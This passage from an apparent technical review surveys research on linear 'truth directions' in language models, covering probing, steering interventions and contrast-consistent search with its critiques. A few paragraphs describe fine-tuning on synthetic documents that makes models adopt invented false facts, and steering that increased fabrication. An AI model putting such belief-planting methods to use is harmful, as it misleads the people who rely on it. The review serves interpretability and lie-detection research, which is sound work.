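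The team then took the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements at layer 11, where their probes worked best, and added three times this vector to the states at that layer. The probability of the correct word tended to rise, even after false sentences. That word was the name of a language, whereas Marks and Tegmark scored their interventions on "TRUE" and "FALSE". If the direction affected only verdicts such as these, the name of the correct language should not have become more probable. However, the test covered only one type of fact and did not compare the effect with that of a random vector of the same length.

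None of this shows that large models detect falsehood by cancellation and normalisation. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Pythia-6.9B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. Between step 3,000 and the end of training, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, and the AUROC of a probe for the truth of the preceding context rose from 0.59 to 0.83. Memorisation progressed ahead of truth encoding, but the two phases overlapped. The truth signal built up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that normalisation created it. They present their circuit as one way a truth direction can arise, and probably not the only one.

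The circuit's use of attention does have a parallel in pretrained models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) studied 14 small models with pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", reading the hidden state at the full stop. In the layers where truth was most readable, attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers did to separating true from false sentences, and one layer later the feed-forward contribution reduced the separation. This pattern is compatible with a circuit built from attention, but many other circuits would also produce it.

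### Truth as a property of the source

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an earlier explanation that also starts from how true and false statements group together. It proposes that models learn to recognise types of writer. Encyclopaedias and health agencies share a style and many beliefs, so a model can treat them as one "persona" that tends to tell the truth. Once the model infers the persona from the context, it produces claims that fit it.

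Their evidence from real models comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only the question could predict whether the Alpaca model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of about 65%. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions raised the share of unrelated questions it answered truthfully from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary question-answering data did not raise it.

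Fine-tuning may have produced part of this gain simply by making the model more likely to say "no". Joshi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 31%.

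Their experiment with invented arithmetic avoids this problem because its text contains no "yes" or "no". Each operator has a true and a false meaning, so the same expression might equal 5 or 1, and each equation starts with a token naming its writer. In one version of the data, some writers are mostly right about every operator and others are mostly wrong. In the other, each writer is right about a different set of operators. Probes that predict whether the model's answer will be truthful generalized better to new operators in the first version, where the truthful writers form a group.

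Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's last layer, whichever type of writer the equation named. They were at least 92% accurate for true answers and at least 79% accurate for false ones, far above the control probes. The model seems to compute both answers and then select the one that fits the writer. A variable that makes this selection affects which number the model outputs without involving a word like "True" or "Yes", as the latent account requires.

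The two explanations differ in the evidence the model has for T. In the arithmetic data, the model can infer T from the writer's name before the writer has claimed anything. Ravfogel and colleagues' sequences contain no names or stylistic cues, so the model can infer T only by comparing a statement with what it has memorised.

They share an ambiguity, though. T applies to both pairs in a sequence, so "the first pair is true" and "this source is reliable" are the same bit, and we can't tell which one a probe reads. The two would differ if a reliable source made an occasional mistake or an unreliable one was sometimes right. This matters for lie detection, since a detector that used a direction for source reliability could mark a true sentence as false because it appears in a conspiracy theory.

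### "True" as what the training text repeats

Neither form of the token account can describe the models trained on four-token sequences, because their vocabulary contains no verdict words such as "True" or "Yes". A truth direction can therefore form without these words. They may still contribute to the truth direction in a large model, since ordinary text is full of words like "true", "correct" and "yes", and tracking truth also helps to predict them. The variable T also depends on token prediction, since it forms only because it helps to predict attributes. This explanation therefore differs from the token account in which tokens the variable helps to predict.

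Ravfogel and colleagues state that "true" in their data means frequent. If the generator had paired Chicago with Canada in 99% of sequences, the same circuit would treat "Chicago, Canada" as the true pair. False attributes are also always improbable in these sequences, so the direction could just as well encode surprise. Negated sentences can separate truth from surprise, but the artificial language has no negation.

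Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth when falsehoods are equally frequent. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and every error the generator could have produced. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%. When the errors all followed the same false rule, the figure was 49%, so the model had no preference for the truth. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

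Krestnikov measured outputs and did not look for truth directions. But a model can build a truth variable only from what it has learned to expect, and these results suggest that a consistent falsehood can become part of what it expects. This does not always happen, since one variant with a consistent error still favoured the correct solution, at 56%.

Larger models can also adopt falsehoods from text that merely asserts them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents that present an invented fact as true. The model adopted the fact even when each document began with a notice that its contents were false. The notice weakened the effect only for egregious falsehoods.

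*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used a Jacobian lens to measure how strongly the middle layers of Qwen3-8B promoted words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model wrote about an invented fact. In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it didn't. After fine-tuning on documents asserting that fact, the signal largely disappeared for it but remained for other false facts. This shows that an internal signal of falsity can follow what the training documents assert, even when the assertion is false. It does not show that a separate truth variable changed, because the lens measures tendencies to produce particular words.

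## Supervised truth directions compared with text probability

English has negation, unlike the artificial text that Ravfogel and colleagues used, and negation can separate whether a statement is true from how surprising its text is. Marks and Tegmark used negation this way in 2023 with Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Those models are long out of date, but much of the later work on truth directions builds on this study.

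### Which hidden states affect the verdict

Marks and Tegmark first looked for the hidden states that the model's true-or-false verdict depends on. Their prompt contains two labelled examples, a true statement about Tokyo and a false one about Hanoi, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the last statement true. They saved the model's hidden states from the Toronto prompt. Then they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time patching in one saved state, which replaced the hidden state at the same position and layer. If a replacement raises log P("TRUE") − log P("FALSE") at the end of the prompt, the new state carries information that the verdict depends on.

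In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of states had a clear effect. The states at the city's name probably encode which city it is. The states at the final colon, the verdict position, already have words like "true" as their top tokens, so the token account describes them well. The dispute is about the group in between, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that these states store whether the statement is true.

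Patching alone can't establish that. It replaces the whole state, and the state from the Toronto run may matter only because it contains "Toronto", which later layers could then compare with "Canada". The examples in the prompt had also prepared the model to judge statements true or false, so the probes use bare statements. True and false statements still separated in a plot of the two directions of greatest variation, partly because all the sentences in a set share one template and little else varied.

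In the 70-billion-parameter model, patching at the full stop had an effect for city statements but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary, so the full stop is not always the right position to examine.

### Difference in means and logistic regression

The simplest way to get a direction from labelled states is to subtract the average false state from the average true one:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with p(true) = σ(θ · x),

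where x is a hidden state after subtracting the overall mean. Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing, and others call it difference in means. Logistic regression instead searches for the vector that best separates the two classes, which may be a different vector.

Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0) on average and false ones at (−1, 0), so truth shifts a state along the first axis. Suppose also that a second feature, such as the size of the city a statement mentions, shifts states along (1, 1) whether or not the statement is true. City size averages out, so the difference in means is (2, 0), which is parallel to the truth direction. A probe along (2, 0) will still make mistakes, because a large enough city gives a false statement a high score. Logistic regression avoids these mistakes by choosing a direction close to (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), so city size has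 little effect on the score.

The second probe classifies better, but (1, −1) differs from the direction in which truth changes a state. Since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), adding it to a state both raises truth and lowers city size.

Marks and Tegmark prove that if the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression finds a multiple of Σ⁻¹θ, where θ is the difference between the class means. They use Σ⁻¹θ to classify new statements from the training distribution and θ to classify statements from other distributions.

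In the two larger models, the methods generalised about equally well. After training on number comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts, probes of every type classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with over 95% accuracy, which shared topic or vocabulary can hardly explain.

### Likely text and true text

Plausibility might explain it, since a wrong translation is also an unlikely sentence. The log-probability of a text u₁ … u_N is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

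log P(u) = Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁).

For LLaMA-2-70B, text probability correlates with truth at 0.85 on the city statements and 0.95 on the Spanish ones. On the negated versions of the two sets, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89. People rarely write that a Spanish word does not mean "giraffe", even when it is true. A probe that measured text probability would therefore do well on the affirmative sets and worse than chance on the negated ones.

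Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text probability for comparison. They had the earlier model LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 passages of non-factual text, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to distinguish the two endings were accurate on the Spanish statements but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and text probability are negatively correlated. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalised well to negated Spanish statements, so they must use something other than text probability.

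*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) controls for plausibility by matching each true statement, about a subject such as a city or company, with a false version whose perplexity is at most 10% higher. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so unlikely text has a high perplexity.) The false version was often the more probable of the two. The probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, had been trained on unmatched statements about other topics. In LLaMA-2-7B it classified 74% of the matched statements correctly, compared with 83% of unmatched ones. Implausible falsehoods had made the original task easier, but the probe kept most of its accuracy without them.

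The same type of probe did much worse on the model's own answers to trivia questions, averaging below 60% accuracy. But Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so the model may not have had a settled answer to encode.

Text probability still affects how well true statements can be separated from false ones, as Haller and colleagues showed using garbled and translated statements. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separability fell as perplexity rose, and it fell more steeply for the model's own probability of answering "true" (standardised slope −0.64) than for a linear probe retrained on each altered set (−0.43).

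These controls do not rule out the token account. The affirmation log-odds concern a token that would come after the statement, so they can differ from the probability of the statement's own text. "The city of Paris is not in France" is fairly likely as text, but a competent model asked whether it is true will still give "False" a higher probability than "True". A probe that reads the log-odds would therefore pass every test that a plausibility probe fails.

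### Changing the verdict

Marks and Tegmark then tried to make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They again used a prompt with labelled examples, now about Spanish vocabulary, followed by a new statement and "This statement is:". They added the truth direction to the model's activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones. They did this at the statement's last word and full stop, in the layers that patching had identified. They scaled each probe's direction so that, after adding it, the probe would score the average false statement the same as the average true one.

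Let D be the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE") over a group of statements. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes:

false → true: [D(false, θ added) − D(false)] / [D(true) − D(false)]

true → false: [D(true) − D(true, θ subtracted)] / [D(true) − D(false)]

If D is 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, and adding θ raises D for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36 / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means that D for false statements did not change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones.

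| Training set | Method | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
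| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the 13B model, the difference in means had a far larger effect than logistic regression, although the two probes classify the Spanish statements about equally well. This may be because, as in the city-size example, later layers respond to only part of what the probes pick up. The two vectors in that example are (2, 0) and (1, −1) after scaling, so if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the second vector has half the effect. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression sometimes did better.

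The intervention effects of 0.70 and 0.54 for the direction from likely and unlikely text are surprising, because this direction comes from passages with no truth value and its probe fails on negated statements. Yet in the 13B model it changed verdicts more than the direction from number comparisons did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability on the Spanish statements may be responsible, but they list the result among their open questions. If they are right, the intervention can't distinguish truth from plausibility on this set, even though the classification tests could. They report the intervention only for affirmative statements. Repeating it on negated Spanish statements would help, because likely text is usually false there.

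Part of the effect may come from damage to the states. If an edit destroyed the information about truth in them, the model would give true and false statements the same reply, and the two effects would add up to exactly 1. In the 70B model, the direction from likely text gives 0.68 + 0.27 = 0.95, which is no more than damage could produce. The direction from city statements gives 1.76 in the 70B model and 1.82 in the 13B model, so it must have come close to swapping the verdicts. Only the 13B figure for likely text, 1.24, still needs another explanation.

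In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) revisited the likely-text probes with Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced a component's activations with the row sums of its transposed Jacobian, which describe how the component responds to small changes in its input. Difference-in-means probes trained on these vectors transferred better from likely text to true and false statements than probes trained on activations. Walker and colleagues infer that their vectors capture the act of producing a true statement. But they measured only classification, so the result doesn't explain why the original direction changed verdicts.

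The city direction's success shows that something at the full stop influences the verdict. The immediate form of the token account does not predict this, because the token after the full stop is "This" and the verdict comes several positions later. The deferred form and the latent account both predict it. Marks and Tegmark measured only the verdict, so their result can't distinguish between those two.

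### Outcomes other than the verdict

Many later interventions have the same limitation. Those in *From Directions to Cones* (2025) are meant to switch replies between "Yes" and "No". *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along difference-in-means vectors switched "True" and "False" in almost all cases for every model except Qwen. The effect is therefore not limited to LLaMA-2, but these experiments do not help decide between the two accounts.

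Ravfogel and colleagues' steering of language names was one exception, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, ran a broader test of this kind on 16 models. They cut statements off before the answer, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the state at the last remaining token along a truth direction, once forwards and once backwards. They then compared the correct ending with a random one of the same length:

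β₃ = [change for "Latvia", forwards − backwards] − [change for the random ending, forwards − backwards],

where each change is in log-probability. Dividing the absolute value of β₃ by the residual standard deviation gives their effect size, which was 0.155 for difference in means. The direction from their own probe, which also learns from statements about invented entities, reached 0.439.

No verdict word is involved, so a direction that controlled only "True" against "False" should have had no such effect. But the result only weakly supports the latent account. Taking the absolute value hides whether the correct ending became more or less likely. "Latvia" is also far more plausible than a random ending, so a vector that just made the model more confident in its top guess would also produce this result. And at the word "in", the text is not yet a statement that could be true or false.

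*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, between the correct answers to 1,024 factual questions and wrong answers of the same type, such as another person's name. In Llama-8B, steering along directions that carry truth information for a single domain raised log P(correct) − log P(wrong) by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more probable relative to the wrong one. The gain came from lowering the probability of the wrong answer, and it was largest where the model already favoured the correct one. The natural candidate for a single truth variable is a general direction that works across all of the paper's training domains, and steering along it lowered the difference by 0.07.

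Ying and colleagues suspect that the general direction did harm because its training domains included sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, so it mixes sycophancy with factual truth. They also suggest that a general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, and that the model may never use the sum itself. This second explanation would count against a latent account with one all-purpose variable. But the latent account makes no clear prediction for this experiment, since a question is neither true nor false, and it is unclear what shifting its state towards "true" should do.

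A direction that separates two classes can steer a model the wrong way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines questions about real and invented entities, which a difference-in-means direction separated perfectly. Steering along it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Only directions taken from the output vocabulary gave any real control, and that control was limited. A token account would predict this, although the behaviour tested was refusal, not the evaluation of a statement.

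Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, come closest to the umbrella test that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. They changed the model's state for one statement and measured the effect on another that depends on it. A typical text contains a question about when New York has its shortest days, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and a proposed answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, they shifted the model's state for the premises towards "false" and measured the probe's score for the proposed answer. Answers that followed from the premises scored lower, by about ten percentage points at most, and answers that contradicted the premises scored higher.

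If the shift had only carried over from the premise to the answer, both kinds of answer would have scored lower. It is harder to rule out that the shift damaged the model's processing, because a model that could no longer use the premises would also make less confident predictions about both. But all the vectors had the same length, and the logistic regression vector had a smaller effect than the difference-in-means vector, so the direction of the shift mattered as well as its size.

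This is better evidence for the latent account than a changed verdict, because the stored value for one statement affected how the model represented another. But the model could still have carried a preference between the words "correct" and "incorrect" from one statement to the other. Each premise in these texts ends with "is correct" or "is incorrect", and Schouten and colleagues edited the states at those words and the full stop after them. They also read the score for the proposed answer at "correct" or "incorrect".

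## What contrast-consistent search finds

The truth probes in the previous section needed people to label statements as true or false in advance. Such labels aren't available for questions people can't answer, and are wrong for questions people answer wrongly. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the labels with the constraint that "Yes" and "No" can't both be the right answer to the same question. A preference for "Yes" over "No" satisfies this constraint as well as truth does, so the constraint alone can't distinguish the two.

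### The algorithm

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one out with both answers, as in "Is the city of Toronto in Canada? Yes" and the same text ending in "No". The two texts are a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both and save the hidden state at the last token: h⁺ for the text ending in "Yes" and h⁻ for the text ending in "No".
3. Subtract the average h⁺ from every h⁺, and the average h⁻ from every h⁻.
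4. Fit one probe, p = σ(θ · h + b), to all the resulting vectors, treating p as the probability that a text is true.

Call the probe's outputs for the two texts p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

If the probe gives the Toronto pair p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The score for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. A useless probe can minimize either loss alone. Giving every text 0.5 makes the consistency loss zero, and giving every text 0 makes the confidence loss zero.

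This procedure does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Reversing θ and b turns every p into 1 − p, so the Toronto pair gets p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.8, changing the answer to "No". The loss is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, lower than the correct probe's 0.05, because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this asymmetry so that a probe and its reverse have exactly the same loss.

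The sign therefore has to be set separately. Burns and colleagues try both signs on the test set and report the higher accuracy, which uses a little label information and rules out any result below 50%. They also describe a way to fix the sign without labels by using "and", which, unlike negation, doesn't treat truth and falsity alike. If two statements get opposite values, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" must produce a falsehood, and the value assigned to the combined statement should be the one that means "false".

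Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that the score exceeds 0.5 exactly when θ · (h⁺ − h⁻) > 0. CCS therefore compares the two texts in a pair, and it can succeed even if it can't tell whether a single text is true. In one small model, T5-base, the probe's 0.5 boundary did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. The probe's outputs weren't reliable probabilities either. On one dataset, they looked much more confident for one part of the UnifiedQA model than for another, but the more confident outputs were right 52% of the time and the less confident ones 98%.

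### What remains to be read after "Yes" or "No"

The immediate form of the token account makes little sense here, because the log-odds at the inserted answer are for a second answer following the first. But the hidden state there may contain a trace of the model's prediction one token earlier, which could encode the probability the model assigned to the inserted answer.

Suppose the trace is the log-probability of the inserted answer, log P("Yes") in one text and log P("No") in the other. The difference between them is the affirmation log-odds. After the subtraction in step 3, the difference is these log-odds minus their average over all questions, so CCS would answer "Yes" whenever the log-odds are above average. Such a trace could also have low losses, because a model that gives "Yes" a high probability gives "No" a low one. A direction that encodes only the model's probabilities for the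 two answers could therefore meet every criterion CCS uses.

Subtracting the group means is supposed to hide the answer word from the probe. Each hidden state partly encodes whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No", and without the subtraction a probe could satisfy both losses by giving 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No". The subtraction removes this information because it is constant within each group, but leaves the signal for whether the completed text is true, which varies within each group.

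Any property of the question, combined with the answer word, also meets the consistency condition. For example, a quantity could be +1 if the question mentions a river and the text ends in "Yes", +1 if it mentions no river and the text ends in "No", and −1 otherwise. If half the questions mention a river, this quantity averages zero both among the texts ending in "Yes" and among those ending in "No", and it has opposite signs in the two texts of every pair. A probe that reads this quantity is perfectly consistent but does not measure whether the answers are correct.

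The subtraction can also weaken the truth signal. If "Yes" is the right answer to 80% of the questions, the signal in the "Yes" group is +1 for 80% of the texts and −1 for the rest, with a mean of 0.6. After the subtraction, true texts in that group are at 0.4 and false ones at −1.6, so most pairs have a weak signal. If "Yes" were always right, the signal would vanish. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that a method that depends on balancing isn't truly unsupervised.

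### CCS against the model's own answers

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with a calibrated zero-shot baseline. In this baseline, the model sees a question without worked examples, and the answer is "Yes" if the log-odds exceed a threshold chosen to make half the answers "Yes". If the CCS direction encoded only the log-odds, and did so accurately, CCS would classify answers by almost the same rule, so the two methods should have about the same accuracy.

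"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. Some use answer words other than "True" and "Yes", such as "positive" and "negative". The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without a misleading prefix before the question. The supervised probe is trained with labels, and its accuracy shows how much a linear classifier could extract from the activations.

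| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe | Zero-shot, prefix | CCS, prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | 56.0 | 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.0 |
| Average without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | 65.4 | 71.2 |

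CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy against the baseline's 67.2%, but more than half of that gain came from T5 alone. The average excludes T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. T0's own answers were 90.5% accurate, compared with 77.6% for CCS. A supervised probe on T0's hidden states also reached 90.5%, so the hidden states encoded the information linearly and CCS missed much of it.

These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem against the idea that CCS simply reproduces the log-odds. Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the baseline for both models uses those judgements rather than the probabilities of answer words. For T5 and UnifiedQA, they took the hidden states from the encoder, which processes the input, while the decoder produces the answer. GPT-J is the only model in the table that predicts text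 from left to right in a single stack, like the models in most later research. CCS beat the baseline by 5.7 points on GPT-J, but it was trained on several phrasings of each question, so less noise could explain the gain.

The misleading prefix was meant to make the models answer falsely, and consists of absurd questions and answers, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With the prefix, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result would be expected on the latent account if the prefix made the model's answers worse but not its representation of the truth.

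The prefix barely misled the other five models, though, and GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even rose. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual text may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy without inducing the model to imitate falsehoods. On film reviews, the model's most likely outputs had been "positive" and "negative", but the prefix moved unrelated words and numbers up the list. The robustness of CCS also depended on which hidden states it used. With those from UnifiedQA's decoder, which lie closer to the output, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as large a drop as that of the model's answers.

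Another of their tests puts the answer word before the review, as in "The following movie review expresses a positive sentiment". They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, and read the hidden state at the end of the review. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while the logits of "positive" and "negative" at the same position gave 71.6%. This is good evidence against the immediate form of the token account. However, CCS may still have found a trace of how well the word "positive" fitted the review. The natural place to measure that fit is the position of the word itself, and they did not compare CCS with the logits there.

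CCS also transferred between datasets with different answer words. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The probe therefore can't have relied on a preference for one particular word. But any inserted answer can be more or less likely under the model, so a probe that detected this likelihood would transfer too.

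### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues gave the most damaging criticism of CCS. Their first theorem generalises the river example to any yes-or-no property of the questions. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a total loss of zero. Their second theorem shows that for any probe, one can construct another with the same loss that sorts the questions in any chosen way.

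The theorems show that low loss is no evidence that a probe tracks truth. However, they allow any function as a probe, and a linear probe may be unable to represent most properties, so CCS could still work in practice. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects a linear probe to find knowledge rather than something else has the burden of proof.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" shows that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can find features other than truth. One experiment used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model from 2022, and contrast pairs made from film reviews, with one text ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". Half the pairs had "Banana" added to both texts, and the rest had "Shed" added to both. CCS then classified the reviews' sentiment at chance level, and in many runs it distinguished the banana pairs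 from the shed pairs with 100% accuracy. Two simpler methods, taking the main axis of variation and dividing the pairs into two clusters, also sorted the pairs by the added word.

A reader commenting on Farquhar and colleagues' online summary of the work objected that this should be impossible, because both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a probe for "Banana" would give them the same score and have a high consistency loss. The answer was that the model also encodes the combination of the added word and the label, just like the combination of river and "Yes" above. Subtracting the means removes the label but leaves the combination.

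In the banana runs, CCS found a direction that encodes neither the truth about the review nor a trace of the log-odds. Chinchilla processes text from left to right, so a word added after the label can't affect how strongly the model expected that label. The CCS losses didn't rule this direction out, so consistency across contrast pairs can't identify either truth or the log-odds. What CCS finds depends on which consistent feature is most prominent in the hidden states.

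A real dataset would not end with "Banana", so a second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduces Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and inserts her opinion of the review at random, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." It ends with "I think it is" and the label. CCS and the simpler methods predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment.

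Farquhar and colleagues mention that the probe might be tracking Alice's belief, or only whether the two occurrences of "positive" and "negative" match. On the token account, it might instead be tracking the label the model should predict next, which is also Alice's opinion if everyone copies her. None of the methods compared in the study measures the model's own label probabilities, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

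In a subtler version, Alice gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. About half of the CCS runs, which differed only in their random starting point, produced probes that predicted her answers on company texts. The simpler methods mostly still predicted the correct topic. The effects were also weaker in an instruction-tuned version of T5, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes predicted it.

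The wording of the prompt mattered even without a planted distractor. On TruthfulQA, the collection of common misconceptions, probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't depend on such an instruction. That is a little too strict, because the instruction could lead the model to evaluate the answers more carefully, and Burns and colleagues had said that CCS works only if the model evaluates the truth of its input. But a user with no labels would not know which prompt makes the probes more accurate.

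Burns had hoped that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could check each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

### How many directions work

Finding the right direction would be hard even without distractors, because many directions give nearly the same answers. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. He fitted twenty CCS directions in sequence, each at right angles to all the previous ones. On UnifiedQA, the first direction was 92% accurate and the second was 91%, and average accuracy declined only slightly over all twenty.

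Random directions also did surprisingly well, so an accuracy of 70% is less impressive than it sounds. Untrained directions averaged about 75% on some of the easy datasets, partly because each was scored with whichever of its two signs gave the higher accuracy. Fry and colleagues report a similar baseline, with random probes averaging 64% across five datasets and CCS averaging 71%.

In a comment on Roger's post, Collin Burns pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts the error rate by a factor of five, and that he and his co-authors had never claimed to find a unique direction. His best guess was that many planes separate the same two clusters of true and false texts. He cared about how many directions sort the texts differently, which Roger had not measured.

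A small example from the same discussion supports him. Suppose all true texts lie at (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then separates true texts from false ones perfectly and is perpendicular to the others, even though the texts differ in only one respect. Finding twenty perpendicular probes therefore does not imply that there are twenty truth-like features.

Roger also removed the difference-in-means direction from the hidden states, after which both CCS and supervised probes performed at chance. Burns took this as a sign that the model has, in effect, only one truth-like feature, and that a slightly better method might find its direction. But another commenter simulated data with two independent features that both predict the label, and removing the difference in means made a linear classifier fail on that data too.

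Suppose truth shifts one coordinate and the affirmation log-odds shift another, each with its own noise. Both coordinates contribute to the difference in means, so removing it leaves only a mixture of the two noises. We should therefore expect Roger's result whether the model has a truth variable, a token preference or both.

When Roger added "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer in tests on GPT-J, CCS at the last layer became much less accurate, but a supervised probe there did not. The added text affected CCS less eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of a model like GPT-J mainly keeps the information needed to predict the next token. The supervised probe's accuracy shows that the last layer still contained information about truth, so the added text may only have made something else more prominent.

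### How much work the losses do

An even simpler method achieves most of the accuracy of CCS without using its losses. It takes the difference h⁺ − h⁻ for each pair, finds the direction in which these differences vary most (their top principal component), and answers "Yes" or "No" according to the sign of each difference along that direction. In tests by Burns and colleagues, this method averaged 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. The gap was larger on T0, at 65.3% against 77.6%. Fry and colleagues found the simpler method slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%, and concluded that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS.

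Farquhar and colleagues go further and say that principal components ignore consistency entirely. The algebra does not support that. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the positions of the two texts along a direction. The top principal component maximises the average of

(s⁺ − s⁻)² = (s⁺)² + (s⁻)² − 2s⁺s⁻.

The squares are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when they lie on opposite sides of zero, which is consistency. The simple method works without the CCS formula, but the value of its own formula is also larger for directions with much the same properties.

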